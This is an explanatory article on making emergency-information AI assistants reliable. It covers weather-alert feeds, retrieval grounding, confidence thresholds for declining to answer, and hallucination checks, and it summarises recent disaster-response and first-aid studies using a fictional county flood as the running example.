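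The software then has to discard alerts that don't apply. The National Weather Service sometimes broadcasts test messages, which differ from real alerts in their status entry. An early version of Fadurudeen's data included ten tsunami cases, all of them tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model's output identified one as a test. Stormwise doesn't check the status, so it could present a test as a real warning. The Python code in the current tutorial doesn't give the model the status or expiry time, so the model has little chance of identifying a test or an expired alert.

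A filter that is too strict is also dangerous. An assistant that searched only for warnings would have found nothing for Hawaii at 10:40 p.m. on the night of the tsunami, because an advisory had just replaced the warning. Strong currents still endangered anyone on the beach.

Stormwise gives the model each remaining alert's name, severity, urgency, area and headline, but leaves out the full description and the official instructions. This keeps the context short, but it may drop the one sentence that names Mill Creek. Stormwise also limits each answer to 500 tokens. Four of the 585 calls in the study failed, three of them in cases with active alerts, and the users would have received no guidance. When Fadurudeen repeated the failed cases, they used nearly all of the 500 tokens, so the limit probably caused the failures. A limit like this causes failures when the situation is most complicated,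 and raising it takes a one-line change.

Finally, the answer should show when the software last checked for warnings. Ordinary software can write this line, since it has a record of whether the request succeeded. The model then can't leave the line out or soften it.

| What happened | What the resident reads |
|---|---|
| The software found an alert | Flash flood warning for Mill Creek until 11:30 p.m. Checked at 9:42 p.m. |
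| The software checked and found none | No active weather alert for Mill Lane. Checked at 9:42 p.m. |
| The request failed | Alerts not checked. The weather service did not respond at 9:42 p.m. |
| The place is outside the feed's coverage | This assistant has no alerts for that location. |

A resident who is told "no alert found" can reasonably go to bed if nothing else looks wrong, but one who is told "alerts not checked" should turn on the radio or open the weather service's own page. If the software gives the model an empty list in both cases, no prompt can enable the model to distinguish them.

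The answer may need to include both the time of the alert and the time of the check. Publication dates are a poor substitute for either. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025) has August 4 at the top of the page and July 30 in the text, so software that read only the first date would place the end of the tsunami threat five days late.

Even a perfect feed contains only what its agency publishes. After the national center lowered Hawaii's warning, the Kauai Emergency Management Agency told residents in *10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded* (2025) not to return to evacuated areas until the county had inspected the coast. The agency announced the all clear in its next release, *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025), and a correction ten minutes later added that evacuations were no longer required. An assistant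 that followed only the national center would have had "advisory" as Hawaii's status throughout, which isn't enough to determine whether a family can go home. In Alder County, the weather service's feed would likewise carry the flood warning but not the condition of Quarry Road, and it would include the county's order for Mill Lane only if the county published it there.

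## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

Plans, protocols and situation reports contain information that a weather feed doesn't, such as the capacity of the fairgrounds, the evacuation bus routes or the treatment for a snake bite. There is usually far too much of this material to paste in with every question. ReliefWeb, the United Nations' information service for aid workers, publishes more than 50,000 reports a year, according to its *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information*. Retrieval grounding uses software to pick out a few relevant passages for each question.

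### From a shelf of plans to an answer

The software first splits the documents into short passages. In *Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs*, Decostanzi, Corbane and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns news articles and ReliefWeb documents into a disaster profile with 17 fields, such as severity and damage to schools. The system, built by researchers at the ISI Foundation in Turin, the European Commission and UNICEF, uses passages of four sentences, each sharing one sentence with the next. This overlap makes it less likely that a cut will separate a rule from its exception ("This does not apply during a flood").

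The typical failure at this step is retrieving a passage from the wrong edition of a plan. The plan's year is on its cover, so a passage from page 40 has no year unless the software attaches one. If Alder County keeps last year's plan in the same folder as the current one, the collection will contain two nearly identical passages about shelters, and one of them will name Eastside Middle School. The county can prevent this by storing the title, edition and date with every passage and by removing plans that are no longer in force.

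When someone asks a question, the software ranks the passages, either by keywords or by meaning. The usual keyword formula, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words such as "tourniquet" earn more than common ones, and repeating a word earns less each time. Ranking by meaning uses a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The software then compares the question's list, A, with each passage's list, B:

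similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |A| is the square root of A · A. With lists of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) has a similarity of zero with the same question.

Keyword search and search by meaning each miss passages that the other finds. "Where can my mother go in her wheelchair?" shares no useful keyword with "The church on Hill Road has step-free access", but the two are close enough in meaning for search by meaning to match them. Passages about Route 9 and Route 6 are also close in meaning, and keyword search can separate them by the exact number. Neither method shows which of two editions of a document is in force.

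Ranking typically fails by leaving out a passage the model needs. Decostanzi and colleagues kept the 15 best passages for each search, so a crucial passage ranked 16th would not have reached the model. Nine evaluators judged 110 of the retrieved passages and found, on average, that 86% concerned the right disaster and 72% contained concrete information. These are good results, but the evaluators saw only what the software had found, so the figures don't measure how much it missed.

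Retrieval can't supply information that is missing from the collection. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had two DeepSeek models write situation reports from up to 400 Twitter posts a day, then compared them with reports that aid agencies published during the same disasters. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, one automatic judge scored the best machine reports at 0.83 for coverage of 15 expected kinds of information and the professional reports at 0.82, but three other judges put the professionals ahead. Across Idai and Hurricanes Irma and Maria, the machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in the same day's official reports. Most of the official figures never appeared in the posts, so a stronger model could not have recovered them.

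The machine reports also left out their date and issuing organization more often than the professional ones. If an office adds an undated report to its collection, nobody will be able to tell later how old its figures are.

The software next places the chosen passages in the context, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. Failures at this step typically come from a plausible distractor, such as a neighboring county's list of shelters. Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but it also adds distractors, which draw the model's attention away from the right passage just as old entries do in a long log.

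Finally, the model writes its answer and cites the passages it used. A cited passage may be real but not support the claim. Suppose the model writes that Quarry Road is passable and cites page 12 of the county plan. That page lists Quarry Road as an alternative route, but it can't show whether the road is flooded tonight.

Decostanzi and colleagues checked whether each citation was relevant to its statement and whether a statement's citations together supported it. In the disaster profiles, 72% of citations were at least partly relevant, and 65% of statements had at least partial support. Both figures were above 92% for the short explanations attached to the system's cause-and-effect diagrams. The researchers attribute the difference to the model attaching sources to profile fields even when it lacked the evidence to fill them. One expert who traced citations back to the original documents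 found discrepancies and gave the system 4 out of 10 for trust, the lowest score among the nine experts, whose average was 6.6.

Relevant passages can also lead a model to accept a false assumption in the question. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, asked their system about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win. It retrieved reports of his 2022 victory and confirmed a second title, though he had won only one. Similarly, a system asked "When does the Eastside shelter open tonight?" could retrieve last year's opening procedure and give a time, even if the shelter is staying closed.

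Across 650 general-knowledge questions, a judging model rated the answer from the model without retrieval above the retrieval system's in 65 cases. About 14 of these involved a false assumption, nine a distracting passage, five a mismatch in figures, such as data from another year, and four a misread table or list. The answering model was small (8 billion parameters), and larger models would probably do better, particularly with tables. But much of the most important content in emergency plans is in tables, so it would be useful for an office to test its own model on them.

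### The right passage among four distractors

In *DisastQA* (January 2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues measured how much distractor passages affect models' answers to disaster questions. Their test has 2,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 written-answer questions, covering eight types of disaster. They tested 20 models under three conditions: with no document, with the passage that contains the answer, and with that passage shuffled among four distractors.

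Specialists broke the correct answers to 200 of the written questions into the facts each had to contain, an average of 4.4 per answer. People then checked which of those facts appeared in each model's answer. The table shows the average share of required facts that five of the models included.

| Model | No document | Right passage | Right passage and four distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1% | 94.6% | 93.5% |
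| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.5% | 95.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 79.1% | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 72.9% | 89.7% | 69.7% |

All 20 models scored higher with the right passage alone than with no document. Adding distractors lowered GPT-5.2's score by about one point, but it lowered the score of Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, by 20 points, leaving it below its no-document score. The only other model to fall below its no-document score was Gemini 1.5 Pro, by half a point.

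Noisy documents lowered Gemma's coverage of facts by about three percentage points compared with no document, or roughly 28 of some 880 facts. But they raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 80% to 90%, and 18 of the 20 models covered more facts with noisy documents than with none. Gemma's loss still shows that a small model can lose the whole benefit of a correct passage when four others surround it, which matters to an office that wants to run a model on its own computer.

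The right passage was always present, so the test didn't cover failed retrieval. If the search returns five distractors, the model should abstain, but these scores don't show whether it would. The scoring also gives no credit for abstaining and doesn't penalize false additions, so a model that lists every required fact about a shelter and then invents a second shelter still gets 100%.

GPT-5.2 covered 87% of the facts with no document, presumably because much of the material, which came from public reports, was also in its training data. Alder County's current plan is not in that data, so finding the right passage should help more with local documents than it did in this test, and missing it should do more harm. Even GPT-5.2 sometimes got the general story right but left out numbers such as casualty figures.

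### First aid without a network

Most retrieval systems run on servers, which are out of reach when a flood takes down the phone network. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) built a first-aid assistant that runs entirely on a phone. They fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on 4,441 first-aid questions with answers.

They then wrote 41 new questions with reference answers based on the resuscitation guidelines used in Australia and New Zealand, and a medical professional checked them. Four large models graded the assistant's answers from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had written them. An answer with even one dangerous instruction could score at most 1. The table gives the results for all seven versions. The "8-bit" version used 8 bits of memory for each weight, and the other six were "4-bit".

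| Version | Average score | Answers that at least one grader flagged as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 16 of 41 |
| Original model with retrieval | 1.39 | 19 of 41 |
| Fine-tuned, 4-bit | 2.34 | 9 of 41 |
| Fine-tuned, 8-bit | 2.32 | 11 of 41 |
| Fine-tuned, retried if the answer was short | 2.36 | 8 of 41 |
| Fine-tuned, checking its own answer | 2.32 | 9 of 41 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 2.51 | 8 of 41 |

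Fine-tuning added 1.08 points, and all four graders agreed that it helped. Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model added another 0.17 points, but the margin of error puts that gain between −0.04 and +0.38, so the true effect could be zero. The medical professional also graded 40 answers without knowing which version had written them, and the scores followed a similar pattern, with 2.30 for the fine-tuned model and 2.40 with retrieval.

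Retrieval probably added so little because the software searched the same 4,441 examples that the researchers had used to fine-tune the model. It put the best match before the question, but the model had already learned from those examples, so the match seldom added new information.

This can't be the whole explanation, because retrieval improved the original model's score by only 0.13 even though that model had not been fine-tuned on the examples. A second reason is that many of the examples lacked what the graders were looking for. None included the instruction to place a tourniquet 5 to 7 centimeters above the wound. For choking, 41 included abdominal thrusts and only one included chest thrusts, but the treatment in the guidelines is back blows followed by chest thrusts. The researchers knew about such gaps and switched retrieval off for seven topics, including tourniquets and infant choking,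 so it couldn't help with some of the most dangerous questions.

The effect of retrieval depended on whether the retrieved example followed the guidelines. Scores rose by 1.25 points or more on four questions and fell by 0.75 to 1 point on four others. A first-aid example based on a different guideline can be as harmful as an outdated evacuation plan, because it is about the right subject and reads like good advice.

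Retrieving from the guidelines themselves seems well worth trying as a next experiment. Salvi and colleagues avoided a different source because they feared that conflicts with the training examples would confuse the model. That could happen, but the experiments on conflicting documents suggest that models usually adopt what a single passage states, and that small models rely on their training less than large ones do.

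The assistant was fast enough to use in some emergencies, such as a burn, though fifteen seconds is a long wait when someone is choking. On a Google Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode, the first text appeared after an average of 6.9 seconds and the full answer after 14.9 seconds, across ten questions. These times are for the fine-tuned model without retrieval. Retrieval would add text for the phone to process before it could start answering.

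Answer quality is a bigger obstacle. The best version received 164 grades, and none was a 5. Salvi and colleagues consider it a research prototype, not ready for emergency use. The American Red Cross already offers an app with preloaded first-aid instructions that work offline, and the app is the safer choice for now on the topics it covers.

### Facts stored as a graph

Splitting a document can separate a table row from its column headings, leaving no indication of what the numbers refer to. A knowledge graph avoids this by storing each fact as a triple (h, r, t), in which a relation r connects two things, h and t. One regulation might supply "flood, leads to, power outage" and another "power outage, requires, repair crew". Software can combine these to find that a flood may require a repair crew, although neither regulation states this.

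*Enhancing Emergency Decision-making with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of this method in E-KELL, a system for responding to chemical leaks in China. In one example, a user asks what protective equipment to wear near leaking sulfur dioxide and acetylene, in a low-hazard zone with moderate toxicity. The system finds the zone in the graph, then follows one link to protection level 2 and another from there to the required equipment. The model then writes the answer from the retrieved triples.

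A language model drafted the graph's triples from Chinese laws and standards, and volunteers with expertise in chemical leaks corrected them, leaving 2,264. When a standard changes, someone must replace the affected triples by hand. A graph can therefore go out of date just like a folder of plans, and it takes more work to correct.

The developers put ten questions to E-KELL and to two models that received no documents. All ten of E-KELL's answers complied with the standards, compared with seven for GPT-3.5 and four for ChatGLM-6B, the small model on which E-KELL was built. Nineteen firefighters and emergency commanders then rated a random selection of the answers without knowing their source. Accuracy ratings averaged 9.09 out of 10 for E-KELL, 8.82 for GPT-3.5 and 8.54 for ChatGLM-6B.

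The ratings are surprisingly close for systems that differed so much in compliance. ChatGLM-6B got 8.54 for accuracy even though six of its ten answers broke a standard, so expert ratings like these may be a poor way to detect dangerous errors. The comparison also can't show that the graph itself helped, because the other models had no access to the regulations in any form, and giving them the relevant paragraphs might have worked just as well. All ten questions concerned chemical leaks, and the language models are now three years old.

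Using a graph also adds a new kind of failure, because a query returns nothing if it uses a name that isn't in the graph. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026), a study of medical questions, every query came back empty when the model invented its own names. Matching names by meaning and showing the model some examples raised the share of queries that returned something to 82%. The study found that a graph helps only with knowledge missing from a model's training. Current local plans usually are missing, so a graph may still help in emergency work.

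*SafeMate* (Jiao, Park and colleagues, 2025) drops the graph, arguing that E-KELL's hand-corrected triples are too rigid to extend to new regions and kinds of emergency. Its assistant for the general public instead searches US government guidance by meaning, in passages of about 100 tokens. A language model also summarizes groups of related passages, then summarizes the summaries, and the search can return text from any level. This helps with broad questions, but a summary may omit an important exception.

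Jiao and colleagues tested SafeMate on 100 questions about emergency preparedness, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 0 to 5. SafeMate scored 4.74 for correctness and GPT-4o without retrieval scored 4.73, which is not a meaningful difference. For groundedness, meaning whether documents support the answer, SafeMate scored 4.12 and GPT-4o 2.80, but a model that receives no documents is at a disadvantage on that measure. GPT-4o had probably learned most of this widely published advice in training, so retrieval could do little to improve correctness on this test.

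SafeMate's main benefit should therefore be that people can check its answers, but this depends on how it cites its sources. In the published example, a resident asks whether to stay indoors after a chemical spill. The software retrieves page 38 of a federal preparedness guide but cites only "emergency preparedness guidelines in the knowledge base", which the resident can't look up. Jiao and colleagues had not yet tested SafeMate with the public in drills or real emergencies.

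### Evidence from aid agencies

No published trial appears to measure a retrieval system's accuracy during a live emergency. The closest is the evaluation by Decostanzi and colleagues, in which nine experts tried the system on three past crises: a cholera outbreak in Haiti, Hurricane Melissa in the Dominican Republic and the fighting in Syria in late 2024.

Experts compared two ways of filling in a disaster profile. In one, the model received all the retrieved documents at once. In the other, the software ran a separate search for each of the 17 fields. They rated the separate searches 3.7 out of 5 on average and the single batch 2.8. Only the version with separate searches showed its sources, which the experts valued highly, so part of the difference may come from the citations rather than better answers.

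Evaluators rated the citations in the diagrams of causes and effects 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness. They rated the diagrams themselves only 2.8, because they found them oversimplified and potentially misleading unless a person checked them. They also noticed that the profiles didn't show each figure's reporting date. Readers therefore can't spot outdated figures, because a count of displaced people from the first day of a crisis looks the same as one from the fifth. The system's developers plan to add the dates.

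Some agencies already use retrieval in their daily work. In November 2024, the aid organization Mercy Corps launched Methods Matcher, a tool that searches past projects and research. Workers in dozens of countries have adopted it, according to Loeb Center's *How a nonprofit's AI tool is giving aid workers life-saving answers* (2025), which suggests demand for the tool but doesn't show that its answers are accurate. Such tools are far from standard in the sector. In Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Final Humanitarian AI January 2026 pulse survey research briefing note 1* (2026), which drew 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries, only 9% reported that their organization had widely integrated AI of any kind.

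The best recent field study concerns people who mostly have no tool that grounds answers in retrieved documents. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, surveyed 89 volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network that provides food and medical aid during the war, and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 49 used generative AI in this work. The sample was not representative, so the share across the whole network could be quite different. Volunteers turned to AI when the fighting made human experts hard or dangerous to reach, which was also when they had the most trouble checking its answers.

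Retrieval could meet part of this need. Volunteers could check the model's advice against medical protocols stored on a phone, even without a connection. The protocols would help much less with rapidly changing local conditions, which the volunteers warned AI could not establish by itself.

A shared collection would also risk exposing sensitive information. Some volunteers worried that giving AI tools details about their operations or the people they help could endanger lives, and for some, even carrying a phone was unsafe. Situation reports often contain such details, so someone would have to remove them before adding the reports to the collection.

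## Automatic checks and declining to answer

Even with the right documents in its context, a model can misread them or fill a gap with a guess. Software can check the answer before anyone acts on it. If the answer fails the check, the assistant can decline to answer (abstain) and pass the question to a person (defer). Someone has to decide how likely to be right an answer must be before the assistant gives it.

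### When to answer and when to defer

Suppose a wrong answer costs C, deferring costs D, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × C on average, while deferring costs D. Answering is therefore better when (1 − p) × C is less than D, or:

p > 1 − D/C

If a wrong answer about a road is fifty times as bad as making the resident wait for a callback, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 1/50, or 98%. The exam penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed follows the same rule.

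The confidence threshold for answering falls when delay is dangerous. A ten-minute wait matters little to a resident planning tomorrow's drive, but it may cut off the only way out for a family with water at the door. If deferring does a fifth as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold drops to 80%, and if it does half as much, to 50%. Once deferring is as harmful as being wrong, the assistant should give its best guess. D, the harm from deferring, also has to include the chance that nobody answers the phone or that the person who answers is wrong.

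A good fallback raises the threshold for answering further, because it makes deferring less harmful. For example, "I can't confirm that Quarry Road is open. Move upstairs and call 911" is more useful than "I don't know". *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies this idea to a model that can stop partway through an answer and hand over. The paper assigns the fallback a value between 0 and 1, which controls how often the model abstains.

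### When the confidence figure is wrong

The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose a model assigns 98% confidence to answers that are right 85% of the time. If a wrong answer is fifty times as harmful as deferring, the rule recommends answering, even though answering does 7.5 times as much harm on average as deferring.

Developers can correct a model's confidence by comparing it with the model's results on past questions, but the correction may not hold for new ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this on Qwen3-14B, an open model. They asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and measured its confidence by the probabilities of those two words. They then calibrated this measure on 500 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test. They also trained a separate version of the model, called a selector, on 8,000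 graded answers to decide which answers to release.

The table combines results for thresholds of 65% and 85%. NQ-Open is a second question set that was not used for training or calibration.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among those | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Raw confidence | 71.0% | 35.7% | 50.7% | 70.4% |
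| Calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Calibrated selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than calibrated confidence did and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining. At the 85% threshold, at most about 15% of the released answers should be wrong, but 34% of the selector's were. Strict grading explains part of this. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses from the two tests and found that the automatic grader had marked 40 correct ones wrong. Correcting these grades raised the selector's NQ-Open score nearly to that of always abstaining.

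An emergency office that calibrates its assistant on everyday questions could have the same problem during a flood, when the questions change and accurate confidence matters most.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the answering model itself to abstain. Such models are hard to compare because a model can reduce its errors simply by answering fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it is far less useful. The second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. A fair comparison therefore measures both models' error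 rates at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training a model to decline to answer with a simpler method, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. The simpler method trains the model only to answer accurately, then uses a separate program to withhold low-confidence answers. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the simpler method's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of TruthRL, the strongest of the other three, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of the remaining two, but it did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

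TruthRL beat a filter applied to the original model, but mainly because its training had also improved its answers. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers.

The studies disagree about how well developers can control a model trained to abstain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward gives direct control, and that moderate rewards cut wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models. Either way, an emergency office cannot retrain a model during a flood, but it can change the threshold of an external filter within seconds,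 for example when the phone lines fail and deferring becomes more dangerous.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. In the procedure described in *HalluScan* (2026), software collects several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "The church on Hill Road" and "Hill Road's church" would count as one answer. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

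H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Suppose the Alder County assistant generates ten answers to the question "Which shelter has room?" It names the Riverside Community Center four times, Lincoln High three times, Eastside Middle School twice and the fairgrounds once. The entropy of these answers is 1.28, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. The assistant declines to answer if the entropy is above a limit that its developers chose using past examples.

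Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. A server can generate them in parallel, so the wait may be only slightly longer, but the user sees nothing until the comparison is finished.

The method misses errors that the model repeats. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, ran seven tests, usually with ten answers per question. All the answers fell into one group in 39% of hallucination cases on a test of ambiguous questions, and in 99% on financial texts full of similar fictional names and figures. The entropy is then zero, just as it is for a correct answer that the model repeats. Depending on the test, standard semantic entropy ranked a hallucinated answer from GPT-5.4 as more suspicious than a correct one between 48% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

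The researchers' grouping method may explain part of this. They grouped answers by numerical similarity between texts instead of mutual implication, and texts that differ by one digit are very similar. On handwritten checks, a version that kept degrees of similarity scored 77%, and the standard version scored 50%. An assistant that groups answers this way could treat "12 free places" and "21 free places" as agreeing, so it should compare numbers and place names exactly.

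Better grouping can't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *HACK* (2025) found that such confident hallucinations persist, and that they became more common when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers that stay the same when the question is reworded are also much harder to correct than those that appear only with some wordings. The assistant's answer of Eastside Middle School, which it learned from last year's plan, may well be an error of this kind.

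Disagreement between answers can also be harmless. In one of Pawar and colleagues' tests, a question about the size of a criminal jury had several correct answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. If two shelters have room, an assistant that names each in five of ten answers will look uncertain although every answer is right.

### Signals from inside the model

Another check needs less computation because it estimates the model's confidence as it writes a single answer. Some commercial services supply the probability of each token, and low probabilities on a name or number suggest a guess. For open models, developers can also train a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues' filter used a probe. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes as a way to avoid the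 computation needed for repeated answers.

These signals catch some of the errors that comparing repeated answers misses. When all the answers had the same meaning, token probabilities usually showed more uncertainty for hallucinations than for correct answers. But in 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the test, the model was more confident than it typically was when correct. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) acknowledges that its single-answer detector may also miss false facts that a model learned firmly in training.

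Pawar and colleagues also trained a classifier on both kinds of signal. It came close to the best method in 20 of 26 comparisons, but it needs graded examples from the field where people will use it. Few emergency offices have hundreds of graded answers about floods. A probe also needs retraining when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, and that retraining the probe largely restored the probe's performance.

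### Testing each claim against its source

A model's confidence is only indirect evidence that its answer is right. When a source is available, software can split the answer into individual claims and check each one against the source. For example, "The church on Hill Road has room for 40 and admits dogs" contains two claims, and a notice may support only one.

*DisasterAgent* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a system that writes damage reports from satellite pictures taken before and after a disaster. Image-analysis tools record what changed, and a model turns the records into claims such as "The river expanded and submerged adjacent farmland." In a separate call, the same model receives only the claim and the two pictures and returns a confidence score. The system keeps claims that score at least 0.7 and cites them in the report.

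Withholding the earlier reasoning makes the model less likely to approve a claim automatically, but a model that mistakes a shadow for floodwater when making a claim may do so again when checking it. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, a threshold of 0.7 would be far too low when a wrong claim does fifty times as much harm as a deferral. The system also doesn't test its recovery advice this way, even though people act on that advice.

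Each claim needs its own call, so longer answers need more calls, though these can run in parallel. The check can establish only that the source supports a claim. It can't show that the source is current or test a sentence that the model left out.

### A second model as verifier

A second model can review the whole answer, preferably one from a different developer so that the two are less likely to make the same errors. This review usually adds one more model call, and the user has to wait for both models to finish.

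Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterVLG*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check GPT-5's descriptions of disaster photographs. They told Gemini to change a description only when an error was clear. Human reviewers inspected 2% to 5% of its edits. About 70% of the major edits were valid corrections, but fewer than 20% of the moderate ones were. The researchers accepted only the major edits. People still found small errors in 1.3% of the claims they checked in the resulting descriptions.

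Three in ten major edits were not valid corrections, so a verifier that rewrites answers without review will sometimes replace a true statement with a false one. It is safer for the verifier to flag the sentence it would change and leave the original wording visible to the person making the decision.

HandsOnAid, the offline first-aid assistant, did not improve when its small model checked its own answers. After writing an answer, the model checked it against a list of dangers and labeled it safe or unsafe. The software replaced unsafe answers with a fixed message of general advice, such as not to move the person or give them anything to eat or drink. The average score was about the same with this safety gate (2.32 out of 5) as without it (2.34).

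The scoring partly explains this, because the fixed message could earn at most 2 points. Replacing a dangerous answer gained a point or two, and wrongly replacing a good one lost about as much. The gate may have helped a little with the worst answers, since the number of answers that all four judges flagged as dangerous fell from four to two. But the number that at least one judge flagged stayed at nine.

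The gate's list of dangers also had gaps. Without the gate, the model generated instructions to keep pressing on a wound that needed a tourniquet, and to begin CPR on a conscious adult who was choking. All four judges flagged both answers, but neither mistake was on the list. A model that can't identify when a tourniquet is needed is also unlikely to detect that its answer should have mentioned one. Salvi and colleagues connect the result with earlier findings that self-correction can fail without outside feedback.

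The four large models used as judges caught all six dangerous instructions that the researchers had planted. But the judges had a medically reviewed reference answer for every question, so this doesn't show that a large model would catch the same errors without one.

### Choosing actions by their predicted effect

Emergency advice often consists of actions, and an action can be useless even if every fact in it is true. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) studies advice for restoring computer networks after cyberattacks. It defines an action as hallucinated if the action leaves the expected recovery time unchanged, where recovery time is measured in actions rather than minutes. Recovery is complete when staff have contained the attack, assessed it, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, strengthened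 the system and restored service.

At each step, a 14-billion-parameter model proposes three actions and simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each. In each simulation, it predicts which of the six goals every further action would achieve. The software recommends the action whose simulated recoveries are shortest on average. On logs from 25 past incidents, this method needed an average of 13.5 actions, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models. Without the simulations, the method needed 20.9.

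The researchers also prove a bound on hallucination. If at least one proposed action is useful, the software is certain to choose a useful one when:

δ > 2η × J × (J̃ + 1)

- **δ** (delta) is the smallest reduction in recovery time that a useful action brings.
- **η** (eta) measures how far the model's predictions of an action's effect differ from reality, from 0 for perfect predictions to 2.
- **J** and **J̃** are the longest expected recovery times, in reality and according to the model.

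If both recovery times are 13 actions and the least useful action saves one, η must be below 1/364, or about 0.003, so predictions must be almost perfect. The experiments show that the filter can still help when this condition fails, but the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also assumes enough simulations to give an accurate average, and three are probably too few.

All the proposed actions may be hallucinated, in which case choosing among them is pointless. If each is hallucinated independently with probability h, all N are hallucinated with probability h^N. Estimating h requires checking a sample of actions. With 30 checked actions, the true value could be up to 28 percentage points above the estimate at 99% confidence. If 3 of the 30 were hallucinated, a cautious value for h would be 38%, which gives a probability of about 5% that three proposals are all hallucinated. In practice,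 a model that misunderstands an incident may well produce three bad proposals together. The measured hallucination rate fell roughly linearly as the number of proposals grew, not exponentially as h^N does. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to the small number of simulations.

A follow-up, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), adds abstention. If the predicted recovery times disagree, the system declines to recommend anything and requests feedback from an expert or a test on a virtual copy of the network. The limit on disagreement is strict enough that predictions of six, six and seven actions make the system abstain.

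The researchers set the limit using 100 hallucinated cases, so that at most 5% of similar cases should pass. This guarantee assumes that new incidents resemble the old ones. Abstention cut the probability of hallucination from 6% to 2%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. Unnecessary requests would be a burden for Alder County's one director.

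Comparing several proposals and abstaining when they disagree could also work in physical emergencies. The simulations transfer less well, because nobody can test tonight's evacuation on a virtual copy of Alder County the way network staff can test an action on a copy of their network. A flood also has no agreed list of six goals, and counting actions ignores how many people are in danger during each one.

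Simulation can even favor a hallucination. An invented shelter with plenty of room makes the predicted evacuation shorter, so a plan that uses it will score better than one that uses the real, nearly full shelters. To avoid this, the simulation would need shelter counts and road reports from a source other than the language model. Even for computer networks, Hammar and colleagues recommend that a person validate most actions before anyone carries them out.

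### Weighting errors by harm

An error rate weights all errors equally. If two assistants answer the same number of questions, and one gives five wrong answers about parking at shelters while the other gives two wrong answers about which roads are flooded, the second has the lower error rate even though its errors could kill someone.

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes scoring medical answers by the harm they could do if a patient acted on them. The score searches an answer for risky language, such as instructions to start or stop a drug, doses, and advice about whether to seek care. Each phrase has a weight, and discouraging someone from seeking care weighs more than a general expression of urgency. The score adds up the weights and divides by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the answer:

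score = Σ (weight × whether the phrase appears) ÷ (1 + log(1 + length))

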